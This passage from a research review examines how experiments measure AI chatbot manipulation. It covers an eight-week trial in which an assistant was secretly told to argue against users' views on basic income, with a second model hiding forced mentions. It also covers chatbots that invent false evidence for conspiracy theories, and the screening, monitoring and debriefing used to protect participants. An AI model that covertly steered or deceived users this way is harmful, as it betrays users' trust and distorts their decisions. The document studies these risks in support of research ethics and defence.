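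Despite this large gap, the study found no significant difference in how often the two chatbots changed beliefs or behaviour on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to make people distrust those around them, such as the news media, were correlated with more. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference, since a chatbot might appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting.

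Researchers may therefore lose little by forbidding harsh emotional appeals in policy discussions, as *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* did. They could lose more by applying the same rule in health, where the chatbot instructed to manipulate flipped noticeably more beliefs than the one without those instructions. Banning deceit would probably sacrifice even more, since Costello and colleagues found that telling a chatbot to use only accurate claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

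### Do results from one country hold in another?

The study had 7,339 participants across Britain and America and 2,762 in India, with each group doing a local version of the same tasks. Akbulut and colleagues compared India with each of the other two countries on four outcomes in three domains and found significant differences in 22 of the 24 comparisons. Britain and America differed significantly in only five of 12 comparisons, according to the p-values listed in the paper.

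In health and policy, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit themselves, both in principle and with money. In policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate.

The researchers take this as evidence that findings about manipulation in one country may not hold in another. They may well be right, but these comparisons are weak evidence because they combine people who talked to a chatbot with people who only read the cards. If Indians donate more often regardless of what they read, the figures will differ between countries even if the chatbot has the same effect in each.

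The policies also varied by country. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, so any difference from the American results could come from the topics.

### How leaving out a topic biases an estimate

Suppose researchers want to know the average effect of a manipulative chatbot over everything people discuss with it, but can test only some topics. Let *w* be the share of real conversations that fall in the excluded topics, *P* the average effect in the permitted topics and *X* the average effect in the excluded ones. The true average is

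(1 − *w*) × *P* + *w* × *X*.

The study measures only *P*. Subtracting the true average from *P* gives the error:

error = *w* × (*P* − *X*).

Excluding topics causes little error in the estimate of the chatbot's overall effect if those topics are rare, or if the chatbot is about as effective on them as on other topics. The estimate is too low if the chatbot is more effective on the excluded topics, and too high if it is less effective on them.

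For example, suppose 10% of conversations concern excluded topics, and the chatbot changes 10 in every 100 decisions in the permitted ones. If it would change 30 in every 100 in the excluded topics, the true average is 12, so the study's estimate of 10 is too low. If it would change only 2 in every 100 because people are on their guard in those topics, the true average is 9.2, so the estimate is too high.

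The error can be large when the excluded topic is common, as the Google DeepMind data show. The manipulative chatbot strengthened beliefs more often than the cards did, by about 32 percentage points in finance, 9 in policy and 1 in health. If people discussed the three topics equally often, the average difference would be 14 points. Leaving out finance would have lowered the estimate to 5 points, and leaving out health would have raised it to 21.

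Many sensitive topics are much rarer than that. According to figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.51% of American conversations with the chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterms, were about elections or voting. On the researchers' own platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations. With *w* at 0.51%, a 40-point difference between elections and everything else would shift the overall average by only 0.2 points.

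These shares describe ordinary use, but a manipulator can concentrate on one topic. Every conversation with a fraudulent investment assistant is about investment. If researchers have excluded that topic, *w* is 100% for this threat, and the estimate is off by the whole difference between *P* and *X*. The right value of *w* therefore depends on which manipulator the researchers are worried about. The share of ordinary conversations is a reasonable choice for a company that slants a general assistant on every subject, but it is far too low for a criminal with a single aim.

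The same formula applies to excluded people. If a study leaves out committed believers, *w* is their share of the population and *X* is the chatbot's average effect on them.

### Why a small excluded share can dominate the harm

Every changed decision counts equally in an average effect, whether someone buys the wrong e-book or stops taking a heart medicine. To estimate harm, researchers also have to weight each decision by how much damage it does.

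Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 conversations with a manipulative chatbot concern excluded topics. The chatbot changes 10% of decisions on both permitted and excluded topics. A bad decision costs an average of $50 on permitted topics and $20,000 on excluded ones.

| | Permitted topics | Excluded topics |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 9,900 | 100 |
| Decisions changed | 990 | 10 |
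| Cost of each | $50 | $20,000 |
| Total harm | $49,500 | $200,000 |

The excluded topics make up 1% of the conversations and cause 80% of the harm. The study would have estimated the average effect exactly, since *P* and *X* are equal. But anyone who assumed that all 10,000 conversations were like the permitted ones would estimate the total harm at $50,000, a fifth of the true figure.

In general, if *S* is the average cost of a bad decision in each group, the share of harm that comes from excluded topics is

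(*w* × *X* × *S* excluded) ÷ [(1 − *w*) × *P* × *S* permitted + *w* × *X* × *S* excluded].

The conclusion would change only if chatbots were far less effective in the most dangerous topics. They may be less effective there, because models refuse more requests and people are more careful. But in the example, even if the chatbot were only a quarter as effective in the excluded topics, changing 2.5% of decisions, those topics would still account for about half of the harm.

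The calculation is only as good as its estimates of severity, and there is no agreed way to quantify some harms, such as a death after encouragement to self-harm. Still, researchers often know more about severity than about persuasion. Doctors can say roughly what happens to patients who stop taking insulin, even if nobody knows how many a chatbot could persuade to stop. With an estimate of severity and a plausible range for *X*, researchers can at least report how much harm their study might have missed.

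### Do results from mild versions carry over?

Researchers who study supplements or a single policy hope to learn something about medicines or elections. For politics, expectations conflict even on whether the effects would be larger or smaller on the restricted topics. Velez and colleagues would expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a high-profile election, whereas King suggests that people might be more susceptible in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

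Somewhat more evidence supports Velez and colleagues' position. They cite research by Tappin and colleagues in which every kind of message tested changed opinions on universal basic income, but only messages tailored to the recipient clearly changed opinions on an immigration policy. In their own experiment, an openly persuasive conversation had, if anything, less effect on people with stronger initial opinions, though this depended on how they analysed the data. But Costello and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbots changed support for presidential candidates, so people with firm loyalties can still be persuaded.

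These findings mostly concern how people respond to open argument about public questions such as immigration policy. They are not much help with King's point, which is about personal beliefs. A chatbot that exploits someone's religious guilt or doubts about a marriage may work quite differently.

It is hard to guess whether a chatbot would influence medical decisions more or less than it influenced choices in the supplement task. A patient deciding whether to keep taking a prescribed drug may have a doctor, a pharmacist and a printed leaflet to contradict the chatbot, while participants in the supplement task had only the researchers' descriptions. But the patient may also be under pressures that the supplement task did not include, such as fear, pain or weariness with side effects, and so be more open to a chatbot that offers relief.

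Researchers can test whether results carry over without studying the most dangerous version of a topic, for example by varying the seriousness of the decision within a single experiment. The same chatbot could give advice on sleep supplements, hay fever tablets and an imagined choice about blood pressure medicine, using the same scale and comparison text each time. If the effect stayed about the same as the decisions became more serious, researchers would have more reason to expect a similar effect for a slightly more serious decision. If it rose or fell, they would know whether results from the milder topics were likely to underestimate or overestimate the effect on more serious ones. The experiment would still leave out the most serious decisions, where people's responses might change abruptly.

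Another way is to study honest persuasion on the serious topic itself. An ethics board might well approve a chatbot that encourages patients to take their medicine as prescribed, even if it would never approve one that talks them out of it. Researchers could compare this chatbot's effect with that of an equally honest one recommending a supplement. If people were just as easy to persuade about the medicine, the seriousness of the topic alone would be unlikely to protect them from bad advice.

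That inference assumes that chatbots are about as good at misleading people as at helping them. Costello and colleagues found that chatbots shifted beliefs towards and away from conspiracy theories by similar amounts on average, although arguments against a theory more often produced very large changes. Medicine could be different, because a patient who dislikes a drug's side effects may need little persuasion to stop taking it and a lot to continue.

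Elections are easier to study directly, because consenting adults can discuss real candidates with a chatbot. Researchers could randomly assign participants to discuss either a candidate or an obscure policy, then compare how much the chatbot persuades each group. This would show how well results for the policy predict results for the candidate, at least in a laboratory. The main ethical worry is that the experiment could change real votes. Researchers could reduce this risk by keeping the experiment small, having the chatbot argue for each side equally often, and debriefing participants well before polling day.

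Researchers could also publish a forecast before each new test, using only results from milder versions. If they regularly made accurate forecasts for hay fever tablets from results on supplements, and for candidates from results on policies, there would be some reason to trust the next forecast. The Google DeepMind results give little reason to expect accurate forecasts across domains, but they don't rule them out within a single domain, where the task and the comparison text can stay the same.

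## Can covert influence be tested in ordinary use with consent?

Researchers can test covert influence on people who have consented and are using a chatbot for their own purposes, provided the influence is mild. Velez and colleagues did this for eight weeks in 2026. Their chatbot's hidden arguments barely changed anyone's views, while a single openly persuasive conversation had about ten times as much effect.

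The trial is good evidence that laboratory experiments overstate how far a chatbot could covertly shift political opinion. It is much weaker evidence about advice on health or money, because people who want such advice raise the subject themselves, while the chatbot in the trial had to wait for a chance to mention its subject.

### How the eight-week trial worked

The researchers built their own general-purpose assistant, with web search, file uploads and voice conversations. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. People who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot, which made switching easier.

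Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the assistant. The researchers paid them for weekly tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and their average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. Most laboratory experiments use a chatbot that participants have never seen before, which may be less persuasive than a familiar one.

On 4 August, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups:

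- **Stealth** (1,422 people): for eight weeks, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- **Control** (1,106 people): the assistant had no such instructions.
- **Single conversation** (632 people): participants used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then, in the final survey, talked to a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

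The stealth assistant could bring up UBI only when a conversation already touched on a related subject, such as jobs, taxes or automation. It was to make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. A second model checked whether each mention seemed natural. If a mention seemed forced and was in the last paragraph of a reply, the system deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it.

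Participants in all groups chose their own topics and earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Chances to bring up UBI were rarer than the researchers had expected, and after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks.

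### What the trial found

The table compares each kind of persuasion with its control group. Three questions about UBI measure attitudes, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
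| Shift in a hypothetical vote on UBI | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Rise in "trying to persuade me", in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Rise in "felt biased", in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The stealth effect was barely statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test. Seven weekly surveys during the trial showed no detectable effect and no sign that one was building up.

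Some participants seem to have noticed something. The stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But their trust in it and the number of messages they sent did not detectably change. A company that tried the same thing might lose some goodwill, though the trial doesn't show that it would lose users.

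The tenfold gap probably exaggerates the difference in lasting influence. People in the single-conversation group answered the questions immediately after the argument, while many in the stealth group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. The single-conversation group also answered the same questions just before and just after an obviously persuasive chat, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

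### Did the message fail to arrive or fail to persuade?

Covert persuasion can fail because few people receive the message or because it has little effect on those who do. If it affects only the people it reaches, then

average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached.

Among participants who answered the final survey, the secret instructions raised the share who had heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (The 60% above is higher partly because it counts any mention of UBI, including ones that didn't argue that side.) Dividing the average effect by this share gives the effect on the people reached:

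0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

If limited delivery had been the only problem, the people reached would have moved by 0.36, as they did after the overt conversation. The average for the whole stealth group would then have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18, more than five times the actual figure. Limited delivery therefore explains a twofold drop in the effect, and the remaining fivefold drop occurred among people who received the message. The estimate of 0.07 for those people is imprecise, but even the top of its confidence interval, 0.136, is well below 0.36.

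The calculation assumes that the instructions changed attitudes only through conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. If vaguer mentions of UBI also swayed people, part of the 0.034 came from those mentions, and 0.07 is too high. The calculation also assumes that the instructions never stopped anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard, which is plausible because the ordinary assistant argued the relevant side to fewer than 1% of participants. The result applies only to people whose conversations gave the assistant an opening to argue its side, and others might have responded differently.

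Even if both assumptions hold, the calculation doesn't show that people resisted the argument. The people the assistant reached heard it in fewer than three conversations on average. The sentences that named UBI typically came to 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. The figure of 0.07 is therefore the effect of a few passing remarks, and a familiar assistant that argued at length might have had a much larger effect.

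Some of the gap may also be due to the effect fading before the final survey. About a quarter of those who took that survey had had a conversation with an opening to bring up UBI in the previous 24 hours. Among them, the estimated effect on people reached was 0.14, about two-fifths of the overt effect. This comparison is only suggestive, because participants' own use of the assistant determined who was in this group.

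The researchers also checked whether more exposure led to more persuasion. They used conversations from before the trial to predict how many openings each person would provide. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations during the trial and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the top third. But if every conversation had added equally to the effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third. The trial was too small to detect that difference reliably, so the result doesn't rule out that repetition helps.

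Weak models probably don't explain this result. In a separate experiment with an online panel, one overt conversation about universal basic income shifted attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with the trial's default model and by 0.82 with its advanced one.

### What each protection cost

The researchers protected participants in four main ways, and each one limits what the trial can show.

Participants had agreed in advance that they might encounter persuasive information. Such a notice can make persuasion less effective. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot that was trying to change their political views, some participants read a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade or manipulate. The warning reduced the change in their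 views by 48%, and adding which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a British study, also found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive.

If the consent form in the UBI trial had the same effect as Orchinik and Rand's warning, the stealth result without the form would have been 0.034 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still small. The form probably had less effect, because participants read it more than seven weeks before the final survey, whereas Orchinik and Rand showed their warning just before the conversation. The form may also have weakened the overt conversation. If so, it changed the ratio between the stealth and overt results less than it changed either result.

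Using universal basic income (UBI) as the topic limited the possible harm, because participants had no personal decision to make about it. For the same reason, the trial measured opinions rather than actions with consequences. UBI was also meant to be an easy case for persuasion, so the effect on a polarised issue might be even smaller.

The restrained instructions limited how persuasive the assistant could be. This partly made the experiment more realistic, since a company that wanted to avoid detection would also have to be subtle. To check this, the researchers took 437 messages that had led the assistant to mention UBI and generated new replies under openly persuasive instructions. A model that predicts users' preferences rated these replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than those written under the restrained instructions. But a determined company could use methods that the researchers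 did not, such as training the model to be more persuasive or feeding it slanted sources.

The platform also sent the team instant alerts about sensitive or unsafe exchanges so they could step in. The alerts probably had little effect on opinions about UBI. In a trial about depression or debt, however, staff might have to interrupt the very conversations where manipulation could do the most harm.

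Some departures from ordinary use had nothing to do with safety. Payments for ten conversations a week and the added economic topics probably gave the assistant more chances to influence participants than it would normally have had. But someone who needed two more conversations to earn $4 may have asked a couple of questions they didn't care about and skimmed the answers. Participants had also used the assistant for only four weeks before the persuasion began, much less time than many people have spent with their usual chatbot.

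Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracy. The trial supports that conclusion for the case where a company quietly promotes one policy through a general assistant. They add that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

### Would the result hold for health or money?

The stealth assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of its conversations, whereas a dishonest investment assistant could promote its fund in every conversation. Its advice would also answer the customer's question instead of being an aside, and the customer might act on it the same day, before the effect faded. These three differences suggest a larger effect than in the UBI trial.

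A pilot on the same platform gives some idea of how much larger the effect could be. For about a week before the UBI trial, the researchers paid all participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions for those conversations. It told some participants that social media benefits mental health and gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, five times the stealth effect on UBI. The shift was 0.10 three weeks later and too small to detect after nine weeks.

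Besides differing in delivery, the pilot gave the assistant more forceful instructions than the UBI trial did, telling it not to volunteer any harms and to steer web searches towards favourable evidence. Still, the pilot shows that covert persuasion can work on people who have given only general consent, once they are discussing the relevant subject.

The study also shows that such experiments need care because their effects can last. Eight weeks after the first measurement, participants who had used the one-sided version were still somewhat less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The assistant was instructed to drop its argument if a user seemed distressed. This protected vulnerable people but also excluded them from the test.

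People often act on personal advice from chatbots. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) asked 2,302 people in Britain to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 60% of the control group. More than 60% of participants followed advice that a model rated as high-stakes, about the same share as followed trivial advice.

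These figures don't measure how often manipulation succeeds. The advice was meant to help, participants reported their own behaviour, and people may well follow sensible advice more readily than bad advice. The finding about stakes is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign people to serious or trivial problems. They thought doing so would be "ethically very challenging". They also screened every reply for harmful advice before participants saw it, so the study can't show how people would have responded to such advice.

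A safer trial could combine features of these studies. Whenever a user asked for advice, a familiar assistant could secretly favour one of two equally good options, such as two savings accounts with the same interest rate and terms. Users would raise the subject themselves and make real decisions with their own money, but would lose nothing by following the advice. The trial could measure how often covert steering works in ordinary use, but like the e-book experiment, it couldn't show whether people would resist a worse option.

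### What do longer studies add?

A few other studies have followed consenting participants for days or weeks. None tested a chatbot with a product or policy to promote, but they show what a single session can miss.

For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Most had 12 conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, without knowing which kind they had. They chose from 16 personal topics, many involving doubtful choices such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. This let the researchers study hidden influence on far more personal matters than UBI.

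Participants who used the agreeable chatbot felt increasingly understood by it as the weeks went on. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than participants who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). The agreeable chatbot had no hidden goal beyond agreeing, so the trial doesn't show how well a manipulator could exploit that sense of being understood.

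Results from a first session can even be misleading. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. On the first day, people whose chatbot had instructions to personalise its replies were noticeably less willing to take its advice than people with an ordinary chatbot. By the fifth day, the gap had narrowed considerably. A one-day experiment would have suggested that personalisation puts people off, but much of that reaction may be temporary.

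Over the five days, participants in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and became more willing to take its advice. But everyone used a chatbot, so the study cannot separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions every day. The researchers also assigned the topics and told the model to keep to them, and they note that people would steer their own conversations more freely.

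As one safeguard, the researchers told the model not to escalate the emotional content of conversations, which it had sometimes done in a pilot. This was the responsible choice, but commercial chatbots may well escalate in the same way, and the main study could no longer show what happens when they do.

Researchers can vary the strength of an influence as well as its duration. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. They checked the settings on 297 people, then ran separate trials of single and repeated exposure. The same approach could help researchers find the lowest effective dose of manipulation, as the rules for challenge trials would require.

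### Researcher-written posts inside the real Reddit

The UBI trial used a private assistant, so its arguments reached only people who had agreed to take part. This is harder on public forums, because members who haven't agreed can also read what researchers post, as happened in the Zurich experiment. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this. Participants install a browser extension and open a real page on the older version of Reddit. The extension replaces the post and comments with text the researchers wrote, while the rest of the page still comes from Reddit.

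Only the participant sees the invented material, so researchers can show different people posts that vary in just one respect. If participants vote or comment, the page responds as usual, but the extension intercepts the action and sends it to the researchers instead of Reddit.

To see whether the altered pages looked genuine, the researchers showed 219 people either two real posts or two replacements, and warned some of them that the posts might have been altered. Participants rated the real and altered pages similarly, with or without the warning. However, the test was fairly easy to pass. It could rule out only differences of half a standard deviation or more, a threshold the researchers chose after collecting the data. It also covered just two posts from a humour forum, and the owner of one had deleted its title and text, so the real page may itself have looked odd.

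Outer Limits protects the community but still deceives participants, who believe that strangers wrote the posts and that their own votes and comments will be public. Someone might describe a painful experience to comfort a person who doesn't exist. Mao and colleagues acknowledge the deception, which they addressed through ethics review and a full debriefing.

The system is also less realistic than the UBI trial in one important way. Researchers tell participants to open the pages, so everyone receives the message. Researchers could use Outer Limits to measure how people react to a persuasive post that seems to come from a real community, but not how often they would come across it or stop to read it. The system also displays prewritten material, so researchers would have to extend it if they wanted an AI to argue back. Its creators suggest showing the same posts in Outer Limits and in an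 imitation of Reddit, which may be the most useful next step. If people responded similarly in both, researchers could use the imitation and would no longer need to let participants think they were talking to a real community.

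## Do screening, monitoring and debriefing protect participants?

Researchers who expose consenting people to manipulation usually exclude those most at risk, limit what the chatbot may say, watch for trouble and correct any falsehoods at the end. These safeguards prevent some harm. A careful correction can reverse a false belief within minutes, though the main experiment didn't check whether the reversal lasts. Correction repairs a bad mood less reliably, and it can't undo the wrong of deceiving someone.

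Several safeguards also bias the results, because they remove the people and conversations most likely to show serious harm.

### Screening out people at risk

Screening can prevent harm that researchers could not easily repair, such as a relapse in someone with depression. But it depends on people knowing about their condition and disclosing it, and a question about diagnoses won't identify people who are vulnerable for other reasons, such as a recent bereavement.

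If the excluded people are easier to influence than the rest, the study will underestimate the average effect. The conspiracy theory experiments by Costello and colleagues, described below, suggest how much people differ. They estimated how far a person's belief in a theory would differ depending on whether a chatbot argued for or against it. On a 100-point scale, the difference was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter.

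If the middle half averaged 28.3 points, halfway between the averages for the top and bottom quarters, the average for everyone would also be 28.3. Screening out the whole top quarter would lower the average to 24.7, about 13% too low. Applying that figure to the excluded people would underestimate the effect on them by more than a third.

But clinically vulnerable people are not necessarily the easiest to persuade. The quarters rank people by predicted belief change, not health, and the strongest predictors were attitudes to AI and experience with it. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Sabour and colleagues found a similar but statistically inconclusive link between trust in AI and harmful financial choices. A health questionnaire would not identify trusting people, so it might remove participants from all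 four quarters and leave the average unchanged. People can also be hurt without being persuaded. An anxious person, for example, might reject everything the chatbot says and still lie awake worrying about it.

The range of 17.5 to 39.1 only partly reflects differences between people, because the estimate also took into account which chatbot each person used and which theory they discussed. The swing was about twice as large for the theory that 9/11 was an inside job as for the supposed cover-up at Area 51.

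Researchers can sometimes include people at risk and give them more support. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), participants saw chatbot output that could insult people with their educational background. The researchers warned them beforehand, and staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress and could end a session. No participant reported sustained distress. However, researchers studying covert manipulation can't give such a specific warning without revealing what they are testing.

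### Limiting what the chatbot may say

Limiting the chatbot prevents harm, so there is less to repair later, but it can also weaken the effect being studied. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told a chatbot to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate claims. The share of its supporting claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and participants' average rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6.

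Part of the drop in the chatbot's effect came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which it did not argue for the theory, where belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for it, it still had 64% of its usual effect. It could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so a ban on lying does not fully protect participants. The ban also means that the experiment tests a weaker manipulator than a dishonest operator would use.

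A limit that applies to only one group can also confound a comparison. Akbulut and colleagues told the chatbot without manipulation instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, but they describe no such rule for the chatbot told to manipulate. Differences between the two chatbots' effects may therefore reflect the ban on deceit as well as the manipulative tactics.

### Live monitoring

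Monitoring is meant to catch problems that nobody foresaw. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes a safety stop for AI-led psychiatric interviews. When triggered, the stop showed a fixed message referring the participant to help, flagged the session for a person to review and blocked the automatic diagnosis. The eight-week trial of covert persuasion had instant alerts for a similar purpose.

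Human monitoring is hard to scale. A study of supportive chatbots in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) ran its one-hour chats in batches of ten, partly so that staff could follow them in real time. At ten people per session, the roughly 6,700 participants who talked to a chatbot in the Google DeepMind study would have needed about 670 sessions. Automatic alerts are cheaper, but they may miss distress expressed indirectly.

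Neither kind of monitoring is well suited to catching successful manipulation, because a person who has just accepted bad advice may seem content. Between 76% and 87% of the participants who talked to Sabour and colleagues' manipulative chatbots found them helpful.

Monitoring that participants can't see should not affect them until someone intervenes, but visible warnings can change their behavior. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a system monitored conversations and warned some participants when it detected a manipulative pattern. Simple warnings significantly changed how often people complied with the AI's steering, so a study that used them for safety would partly measure the warnings' effect.

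Interventions also remove data. Suppose 35 of 100 people would follow a chatbot's harmful advice, and staff stop five of those conversations in time. If the researchers drop the five, they will report that 30 of 95 people followed the advice, or 32%. If they count the five as unharmed, they will report 30%. Both figures are below the 35% who would have followed the advice without monitoring. Researchers should report how many conversations they stopped in each group, and how the result would change if all of those had ended badly.

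### The right to stop

Participants who can leave without losing anything do not have to put up with a conversation that upsets them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* promised full pay to anyone who stopped early. Participants who would lose their fee are less free to stop, especially if they need the money.

Letting participants leave easily can make an experiment more realistic, since people can close a real chatbot whenever they like. But if those who dislike being pushed leave and the researchers analyse only those who stay, the chatbot will look more persuasive than it was.

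Participants who close the browser halfway through also miss the debriefing, so they never see the correction. Costello and colleagues partly solved this with a button, available after the participant's second message, that ended the conversation but let the participant continue to the debriefing. Similar proportions of participants dropped out of the study whether the chatbot argued for or against the theory. This makes the comparison between the two groups more trustworthy, but it doesn't help anyone who left with a false belief. Researchers could send these people the correction through the recruitment platform, though they couldn't make them read it.

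### Can a correction reverse a false belief?

Costello and colleagues provide the main test. Their four experiments included 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again.

The researchers wanted to avoid comparing committed believers with committed sceptics, who differ in other ways. Participants who started near the middle could also move in either direction.

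| Experiment | Participants | Chatbot | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,092 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | 814 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | 818 | Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | 1,272 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 | +16.1 to +23.2 | −17.1 to −25.3 |
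| 4 | (included above) | GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | Belief fell |

Everyone whose chatbot had argued for a theory then read that the AI may have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood this. Next, they talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim.

In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The figures don't add up exactly because the researchers adjusted only the initial rise for people's starting beliefs. One participant in the second experiment started with a belief of 49 in the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That belief rose to 99 after the chatbot invented evidence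 for the theory, then fell to 10 after the correction.

In the fourth experiment, everyone had the corrective conversation, including people whose first chatbot had argued against the theory. Belief in the theory stayed low in that group. It should have risen again if the correction had simply made people distrust whatever the first chatbot said.

The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they would be to share it. The researchers used mock posts to avoid causing people to publish conspiracy theories. Real posts could have misled readers who had not consented and whom nobody could debrief.

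Using mock posts as a safeguard makes the results on sharing harder to interpret, because a mock post cannot embarrass its writer in front of friends. When the chatbot argued against a theory, the share of people who said they would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for one, that share rose by less than nine points, and neither rise was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that such intentions are a reasonable guide to real sharing, but nobody can tell from this experiment how many of the posts people would really have published.

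### What the correction may have missed

The starting level may be the wrong comparison for judging whether the correction completely reversed the effect of being misled, because the correction was a conversation in which an AI rebutted claims supporting the theory, and such conversations reduce belief even in people who haven't been misled. In the first experiment, people who heard only arguments against the theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, about twice the drop among those who were misled and then corrected. The two groups had different conversations, so the gap doesn't prove that some of the false belief survived. To find out, researchers would need to give the same correction to people who had never been misled.

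Some individuals may also have remained convinced, which an average would not show. Participants gave their final rating just after confirming that they had probably seen false claims, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that such answers are rarely a serious problem in online experiments.

In the first experiment, the false arguments also increased belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered. The researchers report belief after the correction only for the original theory, so it is unclear whether these wider effects disappeared.

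The same is true of trust in AI. In the first experiment, trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people the chatbot misled, compared with 0.37 among those it argued out of a theory. However, an analysis of all four experiments found slightly higher trust among those argued out of a theory. If misleading people does leave them with unearned trust in AI, that trust could make them easier to influence later, even after they have abandoned the original belief. A correction from another chatbot might not reduce it.

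The result may not extend to people with stronger opinions. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, tested ordinary debriefings after showing people political misinformation. False claims about COVID-19 vaccines raised hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. After debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than among people who saw no misinformation. The debriefings worked better on harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

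Clayton and colleagues then tested a stronger debriefing, which gave a detailed fact-check straight after the outcome questions and made people affirm that they had seen false information. It improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. Costello and colleagues' correction had both features, which may explain why it worked so well. But the affirmation could have prompted people to give the approved answer, and Clayton and colleagues say future research should test whether the change is sincere and lasting.

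Other studies debrief participants differently. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) identified each false statement a chatbot had made and gave participants accurate material on health and nutrition. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a text and a compulsory quiz. A quiz can show that people understood the explanation, but they may still prefer the fund that the chatbot promoted. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which e-books were sponsored, for instance, most people who had kept their book still wanted it.

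### Does debriefing relieve distress or cause it?

Correcting a belief does not necessarily repair the feelings that came with it. In *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, Miketta and Friese (2024) had students play an online ball game with two other players who were really a computer program. In some games, the program soon stopped throwing the ball to the student. A written debriefing then explained that the other players did not exist and that nobody had excluded the student.

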